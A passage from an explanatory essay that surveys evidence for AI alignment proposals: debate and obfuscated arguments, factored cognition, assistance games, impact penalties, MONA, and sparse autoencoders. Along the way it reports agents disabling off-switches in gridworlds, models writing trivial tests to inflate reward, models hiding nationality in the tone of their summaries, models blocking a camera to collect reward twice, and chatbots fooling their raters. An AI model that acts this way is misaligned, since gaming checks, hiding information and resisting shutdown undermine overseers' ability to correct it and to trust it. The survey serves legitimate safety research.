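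His replies are reasonable, but they don't show how often training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, and they wrote that nobody had thoroughly explored even some of the simplest approaches. The diamond example shows that these approaches could fail, but anyone who cites it as a refutation is claiming more than its inventors did.

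Even rare failures could be serious, as in value learning, because the AI searches for the plan that people will rate highest. But only experiments can show how common they are. (Some researchers have looked for truth inside language models with probes trained without labels.)

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote about the diamond, has since described a plan with a less absolute goal in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The plan is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

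### Debates between people

AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AIs to argue against each other in short statements, while a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If one debater lies, the other can attack the lie, then whatever the liar says to defend it, until they are arguing about something small enough for the person to check.

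The theoretical case for debate was an analogy with complexity theory. A judge who can do only quick checks can settle questions in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a short proof. For example, someone can prove that a maze has a way out by drawing the route. Proving that White can force a win from a board-game position is harder, because the proof has to cover every reply Black could make. But if two perfect players play out the position, the judge only has to see who wins. In the same way, perfect debaters could help the judge settle any question in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

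*AI safety via debate* describes an early experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing programs tried to convince it. This doesn't show that debate works for people, and the AI of the time couldn't argue about anything difficult, so researchers turned to trials in which people were both judges and debaters. In 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argued for experiments with human participants, particularly on tasks that machine learning couldn't yet do.

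*Writeup* describes trials that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two experts stood in for very capable AIs. One defended the right answer to a question and the other a wrong one, and a judge who knew less had to choose. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, and one was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

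The researchers first planned to use judges from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where workers tend to finish tasks as fast as possible. But debates were still unreliable when very smart, motivated judges talked to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question, so the quality of the workers wasn't the main problem. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points.

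Barnes and colleagues tried to stop this by making each round focus on a single disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited how vague a 250-character statement can be by claiming to have meant whatever suited them. The team responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate continued. Because the debaters were people, the team could only approximate this, for example with a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate. Developers can copy a language model exactly, so this difficulty was a practical one and no longer applies.

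### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A more serious problem remained, which Barnes and Christiano called *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update* (2020). They reported that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that contains a fatal error but gives the honest debater no way to find it. Their debaters included researchers and paid contractors. They recruited judges online and accepted only those who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them careful judges who would still find the debates hard.

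To see how an obfuscated argument works, suppose someone wants to prove that the Moon is made of cheese. Yesterday he tossed a coin, and nobody saw how it landed. He makes two claims:

1. The coin landed heads.
2. Either the coin landed tails or the Moon is made of cheese.

Together these imply that the Moon is made of cheese, so one of them must be false. But nobody knows which, because that depends on the coin. He can defend each claim in the same way with another coin, which gives him four claims. After seven rounds he has 128, only one of which is false.

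In a physics debate, a relevant claim takes the place of the coin. The dishonest debater picks one that sounds sensible and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which have to be right, and neither debater can locate the one that is wrong. If the judge checks one step at random, she has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw. She would have to check 50 steps for an even chance, and 95 for a 95 per cent chance.

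The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, because she knows the conclusion is false. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument with 100 steps. If the judge at first thinks an argument of that length is equally likely to be correct or to contain one flaw, and then finds nothing wrong with one random step, the chance that it is flawed falls only from 50 to 49.7 per cent.

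The honest debater could help her case by convincing the judge that her opponent would have found any mistake in her argument. Sometimes she can do this, but an expert's confidence often comes from long experience, which is hard to turn into an argument a layperson can check.

Random checks do work for robust arguments. Suppose the conclusion can be false only if at least 20 of the 100 steps are wrong. If it is false, checking 14 steps at random gives a better than 95 per cent chance of finding a mistake.

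A judge could also check all 100 steps, but debate was meant for arguments far too large for that. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the original hope was too optimistic because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, we can essentially trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA, where the debaters can write out the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano also thought that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check this way.

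The researchers gave no figure for how often obfuscated arguments succeed. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". We therefore know that motivated people could make such arguments about one kind of question, so the failure is more than a theoretical possibility, but we don't know how common these arguments would be if developers trained AIs to debate. Human labour doesn't explain the problem, since faster debaters could make longer arguments.

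Barnes and Christiano turned to ways of trusting what models learn from data without using debate to check every case. They thought theory or machine learning experiments would probably be better for this than human trials, so they had a reason other than cost to stop the trials.

### Theoretical replies

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed a protocol that avoids obfuscation by requiring the debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, instead of breaking it down during the debate. The honest opponent can then check every step and point to a bad one. In the 100-step example, the opponent does 100 checks and the human judge does one.

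This works only if somebody can write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version people could judge is too long to produce. For a large piece of software, for example, the AI would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking arguments down but changes the opponent's task. A *prover* splits a claim into smaller ones, and an *estimator* only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and gains or loses points according to the size of the error.

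Suppose the prover offers the 100-step argument with one hidden flaw. The estimator gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being right. In a simplified one-round game, the prover picks a step and says that the estimate is too low. She gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 points in the other, so on average she gains nothing. She could expect to gain only if she knew where the flaw was.

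However, an honest prover with a correct 100-step argument doesn't do much better. If the estimator again gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being right, she can gain only 0.01 points, and the gain can be much smaller with several rounds. The protocol therefore needs arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. A 100-step argument in which every step has to be right has ρ = 100. If the conclusion depends on a majority of scientific papers and two thirds of them support it, ρ is only 4.

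Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require that the honest prover can answer every smaller question herself. Their guarantee holds on average across questions, so it may fail on a particular one. It also assumes that the estimator can adapt to a prover whose strategy is already fixed. Each split must contain only a small number *q* of claims, because the estimator's computation in their proof grows with 2^(3*q*). This factor is 64 for two claims but about 10^90 for 100, so the prover would have to split the 100 steps into small groups.

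If a correct argument isn't stable, the protocol rejects it. That is the safe way to fail, but it means that debate can't help with such arguments. In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explained that an earlier version had defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. They corrected the definition and proved the theorem again.

### The result of October 2026

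Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Its guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones and gives an answer to each. The other, Bob, doesn't need to know which answers are false. He chooses one at random as follows:

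1. He gives each answer a weight of zero or more, such that any set of mistakes that would overturn Alice's conclusion has a total weight of at least 1.
2. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This sum is ρ. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses for relying on too delicate an argument.
3. Otherwise he picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and they debate that one next.

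If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers have total weight at least 1, so Bob picks one with probability at least 1/ρ. After *d* levels, a human judge checks the last claim, and Bob has caught the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, when most don't. She must have wrongly counted at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of those at random, and 11 tries give him a better than 95 per cent chance of finding one. If she says that only 50 support her, a single wrongly counted paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. With five levels and ρ = 4 at each, about 3,000 debates are enough to catch a lie with 95 per cent probability, even though the bottom level could contain 9.5 billion claims.

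For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100 and Bob's chance is 1 per cent, the same as with a random check. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn a human judgement is to ask for it. Any protocol needs at least 90 judgements to be right 95 per cent of the time about whether all 100 steps are correct, counting those the honest debater obtains as well as the judge's own. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's share to one, so the human labour can be very small, but the honest debater still has to obtain the rest.

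For delicate arguments, then, the idea fails in principle as long as we treat human judgement as a black box. Researchers in other areas have got much stronger results by looking inside the procedure that does the judging. Li and colleagues think further progress requires dropping the black-box assumption, but they doubt that anyone can adapt those methods to human judgement.

How much this matters depends on which important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is a natural requirement, because we should distrust an argument that depends on many fuzzy human judgements all being exactly right. This seems fair for reviews of scientific evidence. The requirement is more worrying for a claim such as "this program has no security holes", since one hole is enough to make it false. A prover might avoid this problem by adding overlapping tests, so that the case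 for the program doesn't depend on any one of them, but nobody has shown that this is possible for most of the questions that matter.

### Ought's film reviews

Debate is related to a broader idea called *factored cognition*, which is to split a difficult intellectual task among many workers who each see only a small piece. If this works, people could use it to check an AI's work on tasks that none of them could check alone.

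The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a case for the claim from smaller claims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes to rebut the case. Each judge saw one step, such as a smaller claim with its quotes, and said how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged every step, and a claim counted as true only if all its steps passed.

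Ought analysed 49 claims, of which 24 were true. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance at judging them. With the full method, 69 per cent of the verdicts were correct. The method classified 11 claims as true, and 10 of them were, but it missed the other 14 true claims.

The 69 per cent figure is probably too high, because Ought chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the results. Two other settings gave 59 and 55 per cent. A simpler version without the smaller claims got 65 per cent, and Ought couldn't tell whether the difference was real. So the trial didn't show whether splitting an argument into more pieces helps, which is the main question about factored cognition.

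Many of the errors had ordinary causes. When the method rejected true claims, the experts had often chosen a poor claim or argued for it badly. When it accepted false ones, judges had usually failed to notice that some evidence was missing, or had found a step too complicated. In one example, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the evidence was quotes in which Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of his review made clear that he meant immature adults, but the second expert couldn't show this with a short quote.

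Ought suggested letting experts explain their rebuttals, checking claims more carefully and using larger trees of claims, but hadn't tried these remedies. Ought gave no reason in the write-up for ending the trials, and hoped to move on to deeper trees and to claims about entire collections of books. Treating such an early trial as a refutation would be a mistake.

A harder problem is that the method rejects a claim if a single step fails. If judges are right about each step of a true claim 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a claim with four steps passes 66 per cent of the time and one with 100 steps about 0.003 per cent of the time. For the 100-step claim to pass 90 per cent of the time, judges would have to be right about each step 99.9 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano had a similar problem in their physics debates, where the honest side often needed judges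 to be at least 99 per cent confident about a small claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

### Whether language models remove the cost of human workers

The full version of Ought's method took 1,552 judgements for 49 claims about one-page reviews, or about 32 per claim. At the same rate per step, a claim with 100 steps would take 750 judgements. Language models can now make judgements like these quickly and cheaply, and Ought later released software for factored cognition with language models. Models can also replace the experts who played the debaters. The cost of human workers is therefore no longer a good reason to leave larger trees untested.

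Replacing the judges is harder, because the trials were partly about what people can judge. If a language model judges well, that shows the method works with that model. To use the method for human supervision, developers would still need to know that the model judges small claims as careful people would, which they can check by having people judge a sample.

Faster judgements also don't remove errors that all the judges share. Ought's judges tended to believe what they read, and on average they rated most of the false claims as more likely true than false. Asking a thousand copies of one model would reduce random errors, but if the model also tends to believe what it reads, most of the copies will make the same mistake. Speed also doesn't help a judge who can't see the relevant evidence. A model given only the words "kids" and "brats" can't infer that one of the characters has been to college.

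## Results obtained only in toy environments

Ought's trials at least used real people and real film reviews, but much of the evidence about alignment proposals comes from toy environments, such as the gridworlds where Thornley and colleagues tested agents that accept shutdown. Some proposals were never tested outside toy environments, which can look like a sign that they couldn't work elsewhere.

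A toy environment can show that a mechanism occurs, and it usually shows why. Suppose a simulated robot earns a point for crossing a board of 25 squares quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest route. If the robot breaks the vase, the cause is easy to find because the board contains almost nothing else. The robot loses no points for breaking the vase, and going around it would take longer.

The experiment doesn't show how often a real household robot would break things, because that depends on how many fragile objects are in its way and what it has already learned about them. A success would be just as hard to interpret, since a robot that avoids the vase may only have learned to avoid the middle square.

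We should therefore ask which feature of the toy environment produced a result, and whether the real system shares that feature. Most real systems, for example, have scores that leave out something people care about, but no real home has only a single vase that never moves.

### Assistance games

An *assistance game* has two players, a person and an AI assistant, who share one reward function that only the person knows. At each step both players act, and both receive

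*R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_A; θ),

where *s* is the situation, *a*_H and *a*_A are the person's and the assistant's actions, and θ is the person's goal. The assistant never sees θ and has to infer it from what she does. (It also needs a model of how people choose, for the same reason that Anna's meals alone couldn't reveal what she wanted.)

The main attraction of assistance games is the incentives they create. Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. Such a model can get higher ratings by fooling its raters. In an assistance game, the score depends on the person's real goal, so fooling the person does not raise the score, and an assistant that is unsure of the goal has a reason to watch the person or ask.

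*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had solved very small assistance games but largely dismissed the idea for complex settings. One reason was that the assistant has to plan while uncertain about the goal, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s to be intractable in general. The other was that it needs an accurate model of human behaviour, and existing models didn't behave much like people. Earlier tests had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small board.

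Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger test in a simplified version of Minecraft, the block-building computer game. A person builds a particular house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. Each correct block placed or removed earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. There are over 10^400 possible goals, which is too many for any computer to list, so the assistant can't keep track of the probability of each one as it could with 20.

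Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy towards actions that have earned reward. One version built none of the house, and the best built 7.2 per cent. An assistant whose blocks are right with probability *p* earns 2*p* − 1 points per block on average, so building loses points until it is right more than half the time. Early in training it is usually wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. The best version also depended on rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

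Their new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by simulating possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or what she is trying to build, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network that predicts four things:

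- which of its own actions look promising;
- how much reward will follow from the present situation;
- which type of block the finished house has in each position;
- what the person will do next.

The last two predictions make simulation possible. After each batch of practice games, training corrects them using the actual house plans and the person's moves, so the network can learn about houses even from games in which it built nothing.

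Working with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27.0 per cent of the house and cut the person's actions from about 200 to 158. Together they completed 79.8 per cent of the house, compared with 70.8 per cent for the simulated person alone. The trained network did just as well without running simulations before its moves, so extra computation during the game doesn't explain the improvement.

### People in the Minecraft game

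To deal with the other obstacle, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players. Two learned to earn as much reward as possible. They built at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people, and predicted people's moves badly. Models that imitated recordings of people predicted moves much better, but their small errors accumulated, and even the best completed only 71 per cent in 20 minutes, compared with 95 per cent for people. The most useful models combined imitation with planning. The one Laidlaw and colleagues chose completed 91 per cent in 20 minutes and needed only 18 recorded games by five people.

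They then tested the assistant with real participants, who each built the same house five times. After one practice round, participants built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, such as by breaking other wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

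The obstacle that had put people off was largely practical. The proof that planning under uncertainty is intractable still holds, but it is a worst-case result. Houses are far from the worst case, since anyone who has seen three walls can make a good guess about the fourth. Earlier work had lacked an algorithm that learns to predict goals separately from acting on them, and a more realistic model of people.

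### From blocks to language

Laidlaw and colleagues left language models to future work. In their sketch, each message is an action, a written task description is the goal, one language model simulates the person, and another judges whether the assistant completed the task.

In Minecraft, unlike in such a game, every practice game comes with the exact plan of the house, and the score is never wrong because it just counts blocks. There is no such plan for a tactful letter to a landlord. If the judge makes mistakes, the assistant can score higher by exploiting them, just as a chatbot can by fooling its raters. Laidlaw and colleagues expect less deception, because the judge would know the task and be as capable as the assistant. That seems plausible, but a game with a perfect score can't test it. They also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to their game, so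 we don't know whether AssistanceZero would do better.

Other researchers have applied the theory to language models without retraining them. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that existing algorithms for assistance games can't handle goals and actions expressed in ordinary language. Their assistant prompts a language model for a few guesses about what the user wants, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and then estimates whether a question is worth asking.

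Suppose a user asks for an omelette, and the assistant estimates a 70 per cent chance that she wants it made with cow's milk. The right omelette scores 1 point, the wrong one scores 0, and asking her a question subtracts 0.1 points for her effort. Cooking at once scores 0.7 on average and asking first scores 0.9, so the assistant asks. If it were 95 per cent sure, it would cook without asking. It would do the same at 70 per cent if correcting a mistake afterwards subtracted only 0.1 points, because cooking at once would then average 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. With a rule like this, the household robot that asked four hundred questions in an afternoon might have asked only a few.

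Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the assistant on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences. Given some example users, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they reasoned more. The users in these tests were simulated too, and the assistant looks only one question ahead. The results support the idea of acting on uncertainty about the user's goal, but they don't show what would happen if developers trained a language model in an assistance game.

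### What theory guarantees about assistance games

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives results on how hard these games are, using a simplified version with many short rounds. In each round the person has a preference and takes one action, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Even a small game with 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player has 5^10 × 5^5, or about 30 billion, joint strategies.

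They found efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which very few computer scientists expect. This limit holds in principle, but it applies only to worst-case guarantees, so a particular assistant may do much better than 63 per cent in a particular game.

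The guarantee requires conditions that real assistants don't meet. The person has to follow a learning algorithm too. Her preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. The running time also grows with the number of possible preferences, so the algorithm can handle ten but not 10^400. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why AssistanceZero worked. Its success probably depended on regularities in the houses and in how people build them.

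In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identified a class of easily solved games in which the person can reveal her goal in a single move. When two first moves are equally good for the task, she picks the one that shows what she wants, and the robot interprets her move on the assumption that she has done so. They confirmed this on a simple block-building task. The mechanism is clear, but it applies only to tasks in which one early move can reveal the goal.

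### Penalties for changing too much

Nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break, so designers add *impact measures*, which are penalties for changing the world, to its reward. Deciding what counts as a change is difficult because some things, such as the hands of a clock, move whatever the robot does.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which measures change by how well the agent could still reach other goals. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Q*_i(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect from that goal after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

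Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*_i(*s*, *a*) − *Q*_i(*s*, ∅)|.

The agent's reward for its task then becomes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ *Q*_i(*s*, ∅),

where a larger λ makes it more cautious.

Suppose a robot carrying tea through a hall has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 points if it does nothing. For simplicity, each route counts as a single action. The direct route knocks over a vase and earns 1 point for fast delivery. It changes the three goals to 0, 10 and 11, so the penalty is 10 + 0 + 1 = 11. With λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the direct route is worth 1 − 0.67 × 11/30 ≈ 0.75. A detour earns only 0.9 but changes one goal by a single point, so it is worth 0.9 − 0.67 × 1/30 ≈ 0.88. The robot therefore takes the detour, although nobody mentioned the vase in its task.

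In this example, one auxiliary goal happened to need the vase. Random goals are useful more generally only if many goals depend on the same things, so that harming one goal usually harms others. That seems to have been true in the gridworlds, where as few as five random goals were enough.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses so that it applies when an agent disables its off switch. An agent that is about to be switched off won't be able to reach any of its goals, so disabling the switch would improve its prospects for nearly all of them. A penalty for losses alone wouldn't count that gain.

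Turner and colleagues tried several versions in five gridworlds, where an agent could get a crate stuck in a corner, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back in danger, or block a pallet on its way to a worker. An agent with no penalty failed on the crate, the person and the off-switch. The versions with a penalty did better:

| Version | How it measures change | Where it failed |
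|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and simulates what follows | Nowhere |
| Starting state | Compares with the situation at the start | Off-switch, pallet |
| Inaction | Compares with a world where the agent never acted | Vase |
| Losses only | Ignores gains | Off-switch |
| Model-free | Looks only one step ahead | Off-switch |

### Which of these failures would recur

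Researchers call the failure with the vase *offsetting*. A conveyor belt is carrying the vase to its destruction, and the agent earns a point for rescuing it. Under the inaction version of the penalty, the agent then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, and so the penalty keeps growing while it is intact. This failure follows from how the penalty is defined, and a more capable agent would just offset its work more reliably.

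The failure with the pallet, called *interference*, also follows from the definition. The starting-state version counts the pallet's arrival as a change, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. Both versions of the idea fail in principle, and Turner and colleagues avoided both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

That baseline also seems to have a drawback. Suppose a robot opens the front door to fetch a parcel while it is raining. Once the door is open, doing nothing means leaving it open, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to close it. We want the robot to close the door but not to undo the rescue of the vase, and it is hard to see how any baseline could distinguish these cases without some information about what people want. If none can, larger systems will have the same problem.

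The small setting also hid some difficulties. Full AUP passed the off-switch test because the agent could simulate its world perfectly for nine steps. The model-free version, which had to learn from experience, failed. In a simplified form of the test, staying on forever is worth 250 points, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so a one-step comparison penalizes disabling it at the first step by at most 1 point instead of about 250. This failure is partly practical, since a good enough model of the world would remove it, but such a model is hard to get outside a gridworld.

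Gridworlds also come with a harmless way to do nothing. A driver who does nothing on a motorway will soon crash.

### AUP outside the gridworlds

The next test was in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make cells on a grid live or die. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) rewarded agents for creating or removing certain cells and measured how much they disturbed fragile green patterns that the reward ignored. It used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration.

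The AUP agent caused 28, 39, 63 and about 75 per cent as many side effects as an ordinary PPO agent in the four tasks. It earned as much reward or more in three tasks and less in the fourth. This was good evidence that the method didn't depend on tiny boards. But the agents mostly faced the same boards in training and testing, and none of the tasks had an off-switch. When λ was too high, the agent stopped moving.

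Tests on language-model agents have changed the method more. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limitations of AUP: it needs a value *Q*_i for every auxiliary goal, it has no principled way to choose λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They replaced the *Q*_i with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. They also adjust λ after every step:

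new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm just observed, α is the acceptable rate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so the two balance when one step in ten is a violation.

The penalty was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, the agent without a penalty had an avoidable violation rate of 21.5 per cent and a score of 54.0. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate was 12.7 per cent and the score 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 6.2 per cent, but the score fell to 39.5, close to the 35.0 scored by an agent that always took the safest action. Violation rates also stayed close to their targets in a separate test on coding tasks.

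These results show that a penalty of this form can restrain a language model, but not that AUP's central idea works for one. The overseers in MACHIAVELLI judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, whereas AUP was supposed to work with random goals and no list of harms. The game also has no "do nothing" action, so the researchers used whichever action had the fewest violations, which requires judging what counts as a violation. Overman and Bayati add that the method has to observe harm after it happens and isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

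*The Helpful Agent Problem* also specifies the harm in advance.

 

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents did each other favours, some of which could harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the rate of harm among the risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Tests that build such penalties into training still seem to be uncommon. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly examined the side effects of language-model agents in evaluations.

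### Training by approval

In 2014 Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which do what an overseer would approve of instead of whatever gets the best results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea in a form testable on language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, whereas MONA credits it only with the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still work towards distant goals, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

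In one task used to test MONA, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Suppose an overseer checks only whether the tests are correct, and gives 0.8 points for either thorough or trivial tests. The program then passes half of the thorough tests, earning 0.5, or all of the trivial ones, earning 1.0. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, so it favours trivial tests, which earn 1.8 in total, over thorough ones, which earn 1.3. Under MONA, the first step earns 0.8 either way, so the model gains nothing by writing tests that are easier to pass.

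Farquhar and colleagues found this pattern in practice. The ordinarily trained model learned to write trivial tests and scored well on them, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model scored lower in training but wrote better programs.

In a second task, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training produced a model that encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't do this. The third task was a gridworld in which an agent could block a camera to collect its reward twice, and there too only ordinary training led to cheating.

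The approval must not depend on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden messages came back, because the summariser could now score higher by passing nationality to the copy. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that just contains the expected answers to the tests. And it will miss good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that first looked like a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems could still do only limited harm.

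This result is more likely than most toy results to generalise, because the training rule explains it. *MONA* proves that the rule gives an agent no incentive to control anything after its current step, however large the environment is. The proof doesn't cover how useful such an agent would be, which depends on how well overseers can forecast.

### Finding the feature that mattered

It is easy to misidentify which feature of a toy environment produced a result. In the loan task, the model hid nationality, but the monitor that penalised any mention of it doesn't seem to be the cause. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model hid it anyway. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training, and that this reluctance shaped what it tried. The experiment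 still shows that ordinary training can produce hidden messages.

Findings can also reverse in a larger setting. Adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects in the 2019 gridworlds, but in SafeLife, four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. A crude penalty for any difference from the starting state often prevented more side effects than AUP on SafeLife's static boards. But on boards where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

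Changing one suspected feature and repeating the experiment is better than guessing. In the Minecraft game, researchers could replace the perfect scorer with one that always mistakes one type of block for another, then train the assistant and see whether it builds what the person wants or what the scorer rewards. For AUP, they could give the agent a task in which doing nothing is unsafe. For MONA, they could lengthen the language-model tasks from two steps to two hundred and see whether an overseer's forecasts are still good enough to guide the agent.

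## Negative results from experiments on language models

Researchers took some proposals beyond toy environments and tested them at full scale on real language models. When such a test goes badly, the idea may be wrong, but the researchers may also have tried a poor version of it or chosen a test that couldn't have shown it working.

Suppose Maria sweeps a beach for a lost ring with a home-made metal detector and finds nothing. Before she gives up on metal detectors, she could bury a coin and see whether hers finds it. She could also borrow two other detectors, or see whether a larger coil finds coins buried deeper. If her brother finds more rings with a rake, she will learn that a detector isn't worth carrying on this beach, even if it works.

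Experiments on language models need the same four checks: a task we know can be solved, several implementations of the idea, a trend across model sizes, and a strong baseline, meaning the best simple method that does the same job.

### What sparse autoencoders were supposed to do

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its activations. Single numbers in the list rarely correspond to a single concept, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It converts the activations *x* into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from the few that aren't. A common version of the training minimises

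‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features),

where λ controls the balance between accuracy and sparsity. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, an SAE might convert 2,304 numbers into 73,728 features and use between 80 and 320 of them at a time.

Researchers hoped that each feature would match one concept, such as baseball or deception. Developers could then see which concepts a model was using and strengthen or weaken them. Training an SAE requires no labeled data, so it might also reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

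### DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

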